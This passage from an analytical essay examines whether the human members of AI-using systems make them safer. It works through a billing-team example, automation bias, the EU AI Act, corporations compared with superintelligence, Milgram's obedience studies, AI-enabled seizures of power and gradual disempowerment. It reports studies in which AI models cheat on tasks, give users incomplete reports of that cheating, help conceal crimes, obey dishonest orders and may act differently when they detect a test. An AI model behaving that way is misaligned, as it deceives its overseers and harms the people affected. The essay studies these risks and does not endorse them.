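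One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Experienced users interrupt their agents more often, which is some evidence for this, although a count of interruptions doesn't show that they stopped the right things. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults.

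They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. Companies can also plant errors and see whether the overseer finds them. For the billing team, that could mean slipping a wrong price into one release in ten and making sure it never goes live. The company would then learn how often the approver catches errors, which it can't tell from her approval rate. If it planted errors that the assistant had already missed, it would also learn what she catches that the assistant doesn't. She may learn to look for the kind of error the company plants, though, and some staff will see the practice as surveillance.

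### Who takes the blame

A human in the loop also gives people someone to blame when the system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the nearest human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for an accident, even after having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but the light on the operators' panel showed only whether the system had signalled it to close.

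The approver was in a similar position when a customer paid tax twice, because she had done her job as the company defined it. If the company dismissed her and announced that it had dealt with the problem, her replacement would still read the same tickets and the same kind of tests, and would release a similar mistake.

Law could place the duty earlier, with the organisations that build and use the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover much of what the approver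 needs. Mitchell and colleagues point out, however, that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A coding assistant for billing software probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case.

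When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second confirmation may add little if both people have just looked at the same high-confidence match on the same screen.

Existing liability law leaves many questions unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that harm from AI can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, and the companies and people who use the application. A company may therefore find it convenient to blame the employee who approved the system's action.

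### Whether a named person makes the system safer

There is a good argument for naming a specific approver. If everyone is responsible for correct bills, each person can assume that someone else is checking. A named approver knows that she will have to explain a wrong bill, so she has a reason to read changes carefully and to complain when she gets 40 in one afternoon. Engineers who notice something odd also know whom to tell.

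Naming an approver can make other people, such as the engineer, less careful. If the engineer misses more errors and the approver catches no more than before, the system becomes less safe. The approver may also protect herself in ways that don't protect customers, for instance by asking for more signatures, or by sending back repairs because nobody blames her for a delay. She may also have the wrong incentives. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the output passes, and an approver whose bonus depends on closed tickets benefits from every approval.

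None of the experiments above compared teams with and without a named person, so they can't directly show what difference naming one makes. Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose, so fear of blame might have made them read more closely, but it wouldn't have helped them judge commands they didn't understand. Of the approver's five needs, responsibility can supply some motive to use her time well. It can't supply information or competence, and it brings authority only if the company grants it along with the title.

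The company could test whether naming an approver helps by planting errors and comparing how many the team catches before and after. It would need to plant many errors over time, because a rise from 12 out of 20 to 16 out of 20 could easily be luck. It should count the errors caught by the whole team, not only by the approver, in case the engineers have become less careful.

In the double tax case, it also matters whom the company holds responsible. The approver could have prevented the error only by going beyond her job and asking how the two engineers' changes fitted together. A manager could have changed the job by having someone check finished invoices against the prices customers had agreed to. Making that manager answer for wrong bills would give the responsibility to someone who can act to prevent them.

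## The argument that human members make little difference

A program in the approver's place would need the same information, time, competence and authority as she does, and its errors would also have to differ from the assistant's. So perhaps the analyst can stop asking which parts of a system are human. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that uses "UFAI" for "unfriendly AI", describes a hypothetical AI that uses people as components, and asks whether readers would fear it less or think it less likely to develop goals of its own. It adds that readers probably belong to such an AI already, because companies work this way.

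Trim's remark that human members may matter less than people assume fits an argument with four premises:

1. A system's effects depend on what its parts do, not on what they are made of.
2. A system's goals need not be its members' goals.
3. Members can seldom change the system's course, because roles, replacement and competition constrain them.
4. A system's safety depends on its goals in relation to its capabilities.
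5. So knowing that some of its parts are human adds little to a safety analysis.

Premises 2 and 3 address the objection that human members matter because they bring their own goals to a system. Premise 2 is that the system as a whole may not have those goals, and premise 3 is that people who dislike its direction can rarely change it. Premise 2 is secure, since three engineers who take a separate majority vote on each release condition can release a version that all of them would hold back.

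Premise 1 is hard to deny if "what its parts do" covers everything they would do in any circumstances. A customer who pays £144 instead of £120 has lost £24 whether a person or a program approved the release. But the conclusion is about what is worth knowing, and no analyst knows everything a part would do. An engineer who knew how a beam would behave under every possible load wouldn't need to know that it was steel. In practice, she asks about the material because it helps her predict how the beam will behave under loads nobody has tried. Knowing that a part is human could similarly help an analyst predict what it would do in untested circumstances.

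### Roles, replacement and competition

The main support for premise 3 is *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It describes processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch points out that persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant is sometimes easier than persuading one person to skip it.

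Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles explain the important decisions better than facts about particular agents do. To understand such a market failure, he would check for monopolies, unions and effective regulators before looking at any one firm.

Critch's more worrying example is the Production Web, which he tells in several versions. In one, companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, and any company that refuses falls behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for governments to follow. They aim roughly at maximum production, and eventually use up the farmland and drinking water that people need. In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with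 strict rules either loosen them or lose influence. All the versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to a control loop in which competition keeps rewarding faster ways of producing things and eliminating slower ones.

The billing team's approver could face all three constraints in premise 3. Her role is to compare changes with tickets, not to question the tickets. If she insists on questioning them, the company can replace her. And if rival companies release new features every day, a manager who sympathises with her may still decide that the company can't wait for her weekly review.

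Leaders of AI companies seem to worry about competition too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published the text of a 2026 statement signed by senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Clark, the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Their request fits premise 3, since people who could easily set the pace alone would have less reason to ask for help. But it doesn't prove that none of the signers could slow down alone.

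The Production Web is also only a story. Its versions show that the ending needn't depend on who automates first, but not how likely that ending is. Critch also treats members' preferences as relevant. He recommends reducing competitive pressure and making sure that agents strongly prefer not to push people aside, and considers the two complementary. He also says that some of these processes are good, such as the routines that keep unusually reliable organisations safe.

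The story fits premise 3 better than it fits the conclusion. Competition in the Production Web favors machines over managers and engineers alike, because people are slower. The worst harm comes after the companies have replaced their human workers. So even if no individual worker can stop the process, an analyst can tell how far it has gone from whether a company still needs its workers.

### Companies as artificial agents

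In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers gives the argument broader support. He starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He argues that companies qualify, since they have goals, make plans and use resources to carry them out. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most in its members' minds and skills. Its decisions often start with one person, and others check them against the company's goals before the company acts.

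Kuipers's best-known example is Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He argues that this couldn't have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. One can describe the firing as office politics among senior managers, but he thinks it was also how the company made a decision, much as competing signals between nerve cells determine what a brain does. He believes such checks usually stop even a chief executive from substantially changing a company's priorities.

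The law can constrain members too. Kuipers cites a 2010 case in which a court found that the founders of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, had failed in their duty to eBay, a shareholder, by trying to protect the company's culture at the expense of its share value. He says directors can still legally consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests.

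These cases show that one powerful person can fail to get his way. They are weaker evidence that members in general can't change a company's course, because other members removed Jobs. Likewise, one person can't redirect the walk to the restaurant by wandering off, but the group can agree to abandon it. Members' influence also depends on the company's size. Kuipers says that a tiny company is effectively indistinguishable from the people who created it, and that companies' independence from their creators varies widely. Five people who run their own billing business could quickly change its direction, but inside a large company they would have to persuade its managers.

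Kuipers imagines a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. If the argument is right, this company would need much the same safety analysis as one with a human staff and the same goals and capabilities. But Kuipers thinks that companies have no imagination or conscience of their own. They can borrow imagination from their members, as Apple did from Jobs, and he suggests that they might find a way to borrow moral judgment from them too. A company without people would need another source for both. His view that people were far better than computers at imaginative design dates from 2012, so it is weak evidence about today's AI programs. His point about conscience is harder to dismiss, because an analyst can't assume that whatever replaces the staff will object to the same things they would.

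### Companies and superintelligent machines

Premise 1 implies that a company and a machine with the same goals and abilities would be equally dangerous. The obvious reply is that their abilities differ enormously. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes his three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what people do, but faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance must vastly exceed that of any current system across many very general areas.

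AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that companies come closest to collective superintelligence because they can do huge jobs that divide into pieces small enough for one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

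Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, makes a fuller case in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work is easy to divide among them. A company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 wouldn't have played much better than its best player, so it wouldn't have beaten the world champion. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee would be.

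He also argues that companies aren't instrumentally efficient, meaning that a person can often see a better way to reach a company's goals than the one it has chosen. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains the term with a chess program so strong that, if it makes a move you didn't expect, you should conclude that you misjudged the position. People don't draw that kind of conclusion when a corporate merger surprises them.

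The main differences are these:

| | Company with human staff | Superintelligent machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | No faster than its staff on work they can't divide | Could have components ten million times faster than nerve cells |
| Copying | Has to hire and train each new person | Can copy itself, along with its skills and goals |
| Communication | Staff have to explain things to each other in words | Could have parts that exchange signals two million times faster than nerve cells, and perhaps share memories |
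| Self-improvement | Can reorganise its staff but not redesign their brains | Can rewrite its own basic methods |

A mixed system such as the billing team falls in between, and its human members can determine its speed. Suppose a change takes eight hours to draft and two to check. If the assistant drafts a hundred times as fast as an engineer, drafting takes about five minutes, but the whole change still takes just over two hours, so the team is less than five times as fast as before. If a program also does the checking a hundred times as fast, the change takes six minutes. Replacing the last human therefore speeds up the team much more than replacing the others did, even though her work was only a fifth of the original total.

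These differences show only that the members' capabilities matter. A company staffed by programs that think at human speed, can't be copied and explain everything to each other in English would have the limits in the middle column with no human members. *Superintelligence 5* suggests the opposite case, a world in which people could be copied cheaply and perfectly with their skills intact. A company that could copy its best engineer a thousand times overnight would have one of the machine's advantages while still consisting of people. So the comparison is compatible with premise 1, and it supports premise 4. For now, "human" is a useful label because an analyst can infer from it roughly how fast a part can work and that nobody can duplicate it.

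Arbital points to one difference between companies and AI that isn't about capability. Even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at a plan to turn everything, including themselves, into paperclips, whereas an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not. Executives may also pass up a profitable crime because they, not the company, would go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the biggest risks wouldn't get all the benefits. These limits come from what the members want and fear, so a machine with the same skills might not have them. Premise 3 requires that these limits seldom make a difference, which neither the Production Web nor the firing of Jobs shows.

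### Swapping the approver

Critch tells two stories that are close to a swap test, with machines replacing people. Two countries each have an AI system that watches the other country for signs of an attack. In one story, each system automatically responds to an apparent attack by annihilating the enemy. In the other, each system alerts people who have public instructions to annihilate the enemy. In both stories, one country's system malfunctions and everybody dies.

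Critch uses the pair to show that the danger comes from deterring threats with threats. But the human version ends the same way only because the people in it obey their instructions. The pair therefore shows that obedient humans add no safety in this case, but it doesn't show whether real people would obey.

The billing team allows a more detailed test. Suppose the approver has reviewed 200 weekly versions containing 8,000 changes in all. Twelve versions each contained a hazard caused by a single bad change. She sent back eight of these and released four. She also sent back ten harmless versions. The company now replaces her with an AI model that would have made the same 200 decisions.

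A lot stays the same, so an analyst could keep most of her tables and change only a name. On those 200 versions, the model misses the same third of the hazards and raises the same ten false alarms. It also has the same place in the control structure, with the same feedback and powers, so the hazards that come from this arrangement are unchanged. The model can't compare what customers paid with what they agreed to pay, because nobody shows it either figure. It can leave the double discount live by holding back the repair. An engineer's change can still make a colleague's invoice add tax twice, and a test that follows a price from the repository to the finished invoice would still catch it.

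Even so, the same record is worse evidence about the model than about the approver. She made her decisions without trying to match anything, so they are a fair sample of her judgment. If the company trained the model until it matched all 200 decisions, the model may have learned those answers without learning how to judge a new version. The company could train it on 150 versions and test it on the other 50, but only about three of those would contain a hazard, which is too few to measure how often the model misses one.

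The record also doesn't settle whether the model would match the approver in unfamiliar cases. A situation that arises in 1.5% of weeks has about a 5% chance of never arising in 200 weeks, yet it would come up about three times in the next 200. The approver and the model may handle it very differently, because different rules can produce the same record. Perhaps she sends back versions whose pricing logic looks wrong, while the model has learned that bad versions usually alter more than 30 files. She would then send back a two-file change that removes a customer's discount, and the model would approve it.

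Volume may change too. The approver reviews 40 changes in two hours, so 2,000 would take her 100 hours. Her reading speed limits how much the team can release, although nobody recorded it as a safety constraint. She misses one hazard in 2,000 changes, or about one every 50 weeks. If the company uses the model's speed to release 2,000 changes a week, the same rate produces one missed hazard a week. The model's maker can also sell copies to 500 other companies, which would then share its blind spots.

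A strict swap would keep the volume at 40 changes a week, and the company could enforce that with a rule. But the company probably wants to replace the approver partly to make changes faster, so an analysis that assumes the same volume would probably not describe the system the company plans to run.

Errors shared with the assistant are harder to detect in advance, because the record covers only the assistant's past mistakes. Suppose the assistant's maker releases a new version that makes 12 pricing mistakes over the next four years. If the approver's misses are unrelated to the causes of these mistakes, she misses about four. If the replacement runs on the same new model and shares the misunderstanding behind six of the mistakes, it misses those six and a third of the others, for a total of eight. People's errors can also resemble a model's, but in the experiment by Shi and colleagues they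 did so less than another model's errors did.

Finally, the approver may never have received a wrongful order in the 200 weeks. Suppose a manager tells her to release a version that adds a £2 fee customers never agreed to. She might refuse and warn someone outside the company, or she might give in because she needs the job. The model might refuse because of its training, or it might obey. If it refused, the manager could reword its instructions until it complied. He can't change the approver this way. He can replace her if he finds someone more willing, but she would leave knowing what he had asked her to do.

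The model is, however, easier to test than the approver. The company can give a copy of it a thousand wrongful orders in an afternoon, along with tickets that contain unfamiliar traps, whereas the approver would become suspicious after the second fake order. The analyst could eventually learn more about the model from such tests than she knows about any person, provided the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

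The argument holds for behaviour the analyst already knows the approver shows and for hazards that come from how the team is organised, but not for behaviour that nobody has observed. For unobserved behaviour, knowing that the approver is human gives the analyst some idea of what to expect, and knowing that a model has replaced the approver gives the analyst different things to check.

### Whether the danger lies in learned models

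The commenter on *Tristan's Projects* blamed powerful deep-learning models rather than such systems in general. If he is right, the analyst should care a great deal about what a system's parts are, even if being human isn't the property that matters most.

Trim replied that a model of this kind, like the explosive C4, does harm through the system it joins. In *Tristan's Projects* he also hesitates to call the safe systems aligned, preferring to say that their alignment is sufficient for their capabilities, which restates premise 4. The billing company could tolerate an assistant with a poor grasp of what customers want if the assistant could only suggest file names, but not if it could charge customers' cards. Trim adds that some systems without deep learning, such as markets and cult-like movements, are much less clearly safe than thermostats, and that others, such as diseases and addictions,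 are plainly harmful. These examples are good evidence against the view that only learned models can be dangerous.

Premise 4 supports only part of the reply, however, because it makes safety depend only on a system's goals. The double tax overcharged customers, although no person or system was aiming to overcharge them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) raises a related doubt, arguing that a system of rational agents need not maximise any single measure of value and differs in structure from a single agent. If the analyst looked only for such a system's goal, she might find none and wrongly conclude that the system was safe. She also has to examine how its parts interact, as she did when she mapped who controlled what in the billing team.

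The comparison with explosives also supports the commenter more than Trim intended. C4 harms people only when somebody builds it into something, but governments restrict who can buy it before they know what that will be. They know enough about the material to predict that many of the things people might build with it would be dangerous. A company can similarly test a learned model and limit its access before any team starts using it, and then examine the team as well.

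Employers know from long experience that staff get tired, take holidays, talk to each other and sometimes object, and they design jobs with this in mind. They have had far less time to learn how AI models behave in the workplace, and a model's behaviour can change overnight when its maker updates it.

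## What human members can change

The four-premise argument assumes that a system's members can seldom change its course. If a manager orders the billing team's approver to release the £2 fee that customers never agreed to, she could refuse to sign, say she needs another week, or tell a regulator. If people often do such things and machines seldom do, the analyst needs to know which members of the team are human. This may also matter because a company can harm its staff in ways it can't harm a spreadsheet, and because institutions treat people better while they depend on them.

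### People who refuse orders

The argument from refusal has four steps:

1. Many harmful plans need the cooperation of people other than the person who orders them.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or report a harmful order.
3. Machines in the same jobs would do so less often.
4. So replacing the people with machines makes harmful plans easier to carry out.

The best direct evidence for the third step comes from 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the studies. In one task, participants see a die roll and report the number, earning more money for reporting higher numbers. In another, they report their income for tax and can gain by misreporting it.

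To compare people with machines, the researchers had participants write instructions in their own words for an agent to follow. Other people then carried out the instructions, and so did the language model GPT-4. The human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. The table shows how often each kind of agent complied:

| | Honest instructions | Fully dishonest, die roll | Fully dishonest, tax |
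| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human agents | Over 96% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | Over 96% | 93% | 61% |

The researchers think the machines complied more because cheating places no moral burden on them, or at least not the kind it places on people. But the stakes were small, and nobody could dismiss the human agents for refusing. An approver who could lose a job they depend on might comply more often.

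People were also less honest when they delegated to a machine. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote rules for a machine to follow, and about half when they chose the data to train it on. When they only had to choose a point on a scale between accuracy and profit, 12–16% were honest. A manager who would hesitate to tell anyone to overcharge customers may find it easier to give a program the goal of raising revenue.

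The researchers also tried safeguards, and the most effective was an explicit ban on cheating at that particular task, written into the user's prompt. This doesn't help much when the user wants the cheating.

### Newer models

These studies used older models, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with human agents on 2026 models. Related experiments suggest that the result would depend heavily on the model.

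*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models by prompting them to help suppress evidence of a crime for the sake of a company's profits. Most helped, and very often they wrote in their reasoning that they were covering up a crime. Four models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, consistently refused. The paper warns that these four may have been trained on similar scenarios or recognised the test.

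Good behaviour in one kind of test doesn't guarantee it in another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put AI agents in teams and recorded whether they cheated, depending on whether a teammate was silent, honest or deviant. Nobody ordered the agents to cheat, so this is a test of restraint and not of disobedience. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated, for five of the seven models:

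| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Deviant teammate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An analyst who knows only that the approver's replacement is "an AI model" therefore knows very little about its restraint. Asking the model what it would do may not help. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated on 86% of coding tasks that had no honest solution. Across five models, stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to cheating, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Three of the models cheated in 264 episodes, and only 72 of their reports to the user clearly explained the problem with the task.

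### What Milgram's volunteers did

People are also poor at predicting their own obedience. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. When Milgram described the procedure to other people, all of them predicted they would stop before the end. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

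This is a problem for the argument from refusal. If 65% of people will give a stranger what appear to be dangerous electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat tells them to continue, the approver is unlikely to refuse when only £2 is at stake.

A 2014 analysis was less bleak. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% of the 740 volunteers had gone to the end. The rate depended partly on how close the volunteer was to the victim and how insistent the experimenter was. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the last switch.

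In 2020, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues published a reanalysis of an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were hurting the man gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. So some of the obedience may have come from people who suspected a trick. But the volunteers reported their beliefs afterwards, when those who had obeyed had a good reason to say they never believed they were hurting him.

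On the billing team, the approver's willingness to refuse therefore depends partly on how the company arranges her work. She never meets the customers, which makes it easier to obey. She would be more likely to refuse if she could see what the fee does to a particular household, or if an engineer had already refused to write the code.

Some AI models respond to similar pressures. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated less than half as often with an honest teammate as with a deviant one. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that AI agents complied with unsafe requests more often when given lower status than the agent asking, though some of the requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3 and GPT-4, prompted to act as Milgram's volunteers, also gave escalating shocks. These models may simply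 have been repeating the outcome they learned from published accounts of Milgram's study.

### Seizing power without helpers

Refusal matters most when the order is to help somebody take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group do this with far fewer helpers. Leaders who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. A leader with AI systems that can fight, administer and plan no longer has to persuade these people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with loyalties someone has hidden in them, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems.

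Anthropic expresses the same worry in its constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the order comes from Anthropic.

A dishonest plan is less likely to be carried out if it needs several people who decide independently. Suppose it needs three people, and each would comply with a dishonest order 42% of the time, as in the die-roll task. The chance that all three comply is 0.42³, or about 7%. Three independent programs that each comply 93% of the time would all comply in about 80% of cases. If the programs are copies of one model and always respond alike, the chance is 93% however many copies the plan needs.

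Copies could also make refusal more dependable. If a model complied with such orders only 1% of the time, a leader would get little help from a thousand copies of it. But he could reword the order and try again with a fresh copy that doesn't remember the last attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, he would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. A general who kept giving such an order to the same colonel would probably be imprisoned before making that many attempts. A leader who controls the model's training could also remove its tendency to refuse from every copy at once.

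Dictators have usually found enough helpers, which is some reason to doubt that needing human helpers is much of a barrier. Dividing the work may even make people more willing. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer did a minor task while somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 volunteers (92.5%) continued to the end. GPT-4's rate in the die-roll task was almost the same, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison. If three helpers each had a 92.5% chance of complying, independently of one another, all three would comply in 79% of cases. Adding people to a plan therefore gives it more chances to fail, but it can also make each person feel less responsible.

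The need for people's cooperation therefore limits seizures of power but does not reliably prevent them. Its drawback is that people who can block illegal orders can also block lawful ones.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* commentary, points out that we usually reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Moral commitment matters when deciding whether a refusal deserves respect, but it matters less for safety, because the customer keeps the £2 whether the approver refused from conscience or a program refused because of its training.

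The customer is protected when a person or machine is willing to refuse an illegal order, each refusal is independent of the others, and the person giving the order can't remove that willingness to refuse. It also helps if outsiders hear about the order. Machines could have all these properties. For instance, a company could use models from several makers, and a regulator could hold the only authority to change how they respond to illegal orders. People already have most of these properties, since a manager can't retrain his staff overnight and they can tell people outside the company about the order.

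Anthropic's constitution includes absolute rules against helping with certain harms, but those rules restrict only what Claude does and don't require it to stop anyone else. A model could decline the order, tell nobody outside the company, and still follow them perfectly, so reporting needs separate attention.

### Institutions that need people

People can also influence an institution by threatening to leave, even if they don't refuse any particular order. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The employees had no formal say in the appointment, but the company would have been worth much less without them. Members can change a company's course this way, but they won't necessarily make it safer.

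Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies rely on this kind of dependence and that AI could slowly remove it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people control them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they can't function without them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
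3. AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking, because organisations that hold back lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. The explicit controls weaken too, since voters can hardly judge policies that only machines understand.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to the others. Firms that grow rich from automation can pay for political campaigns, for instance, and AI-made media can change how people vote.
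6. People end up unable to steer their societies, possibly for good, although no machine ever seized power and nobody chose this result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that this could lead to an effective state, run by AI, in which people have no democratic way to take part. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

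The billing company needs its engineers, so a manager listens when they complain about working every weekend. He has less reason to listen if the assistant writes nearly all the code. A different dependence protects customers, because the company needs their money and they can take it elsewhere. Replacing the whole staff wouldn't end that protection, but it would remove the people who might have warned customers about the fee.

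Oil-rich states offer a rough preview of the fourth step. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less, and many political scientists think this helps it avoid answering to them. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. So strong institutions may survive a fall in the government's dependence on its citizens, at least when the institutions are in place first. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and tax office.

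### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The third step does require AI to keep taking over new work. If AI stalled at drafting code and answering letters, institutions would still need people for the rest. A partial stall wouldn't restore influence people had already lost, though, and those replaced might struggle to get their jobs back.

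Another objection is that people can matter to an institution without working for it. Pensioners do no paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting is one of the controls that AI weakens. Pensioners' votes also depend on workers, who count the ballots and would have to enforce any decision to ignore the result. If machines did both jobs, whoever controlled the machines would decide whether those votes counted.

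Giving people loyal AI assistants might not preserve the influence of human values. The assistants could defend people's interests by helping them understand tax law, organise with neighbours and bargain with employers better than anyone can today. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before workers compete with fully independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams get more done, they may win even when their output fits human values less well than the work of people alone. Human values would then lose influence even though every team has human members, so the presence of people would wrongly reassure an analyst.

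The claim that the loss could be permanent needs its own support. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Nobody knows the real figures, but if the chance of losing influence were 50% and the chance of never recovering it afterwards were 20%, the chance of permanent loss would be 10%. The same paper notes that people could keep their formal authority after losing their real influence, so the existence of elections and boards wouldn't show that people still had influence.

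Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which disruption alone can take away. They also treat control as relative to a particular person or group. A few owners might keep firm control of a society in which everyone else had lost control, and an average across all humans would not show this.

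### Falling dependence inside an AI company

AI companies may be among the first organizations to depend less on their staff. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. This is a fast change in the direction Kulveit and colleagues describe.

However, this is one company's report about itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overrates the contribution of related models would inflate the figure. Humans also supervise the work that Claude leads.

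Even an exact figure for the share of work wouldn't measure dependence. If the other 74% can't be done without people, the company still needs them, and those who remain might have more bargaining power than before. A better measure would be how long the company could keep going if its researchers walked out. For the billing team, the analyst could ask what would still get done in a week when all five people were away. If the answer changes from "nothing" to "almost everything" over two years, the staff have lost much of their influence, even if the organisational chart hasn't changed.

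A machine can be as necessary to a company as any employee, but the benefit goes to somebody else. If the billing company can't operate without its assistant, the assistant's maker can raise the price. If the assistant bargained for itself, the company might serve the assistant better, but that wouldn't help customers or staff much. Being human therefore matters more here than it does for refusal. The dependence is valuable because the institution has to keep people happy, and we want it to serve people.

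### Members who can lose

Third, it matters which members are human because harm to a person belongs on the analyst's list of losses. The billing company listed only wrong payments and leaked card details. It left out harm to the on-call engineer who hasn't slept properly for a month, and to the approver whom the company dismisses for an error she couldn't have seen.

These harms change the result of the swap test. When a program replaces the approver, the hazards to customers may stay the same, but the analyst can remove unfair dismissal from the list. The analyst should add the approver's lost salary, unless the company has found the approver other work. A change that makes the system safer for customers could leave its former members worse off.

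The definition of success also depends partly on what members want, because the system usually affects them. Members can also say what hurts them, and the company may learn from a complaint about overwork that nobody is reading the changes properly.

The relevant property is the capacity to be harmed. If an AI program turned out to have it, harm to the program would belong on the list too.

### Staff who gain from a bad loan

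Members' interests can point the wrong way when the people who lose are outside. Suppose a bank pays its loan officers £200 for every loan. Some borrowers are likely to fall behind, and a loan to one of them earns the bank £800 on average after the bonus but costs the borrower £1,500 in fees and lost possessions. Ten officers each make 50 of these loans in a year:

| | Gain or loss per loan | Gain or loss per year |
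| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan officers | +£200 | +£100,000 (£10,000 each) |
| Bank | +£800 | +£400,000 |
| Borrowers | −£1,500 | −£750,000 |

An analyst who interviewed only the bank's members would find them satisfied and might call the bank aligned. The officers are human and free to refuse, but their bonuses give them a strong reason not to. They would also probably oppose any fix, such as paying the bonus only after the borrower has made a year of payments.

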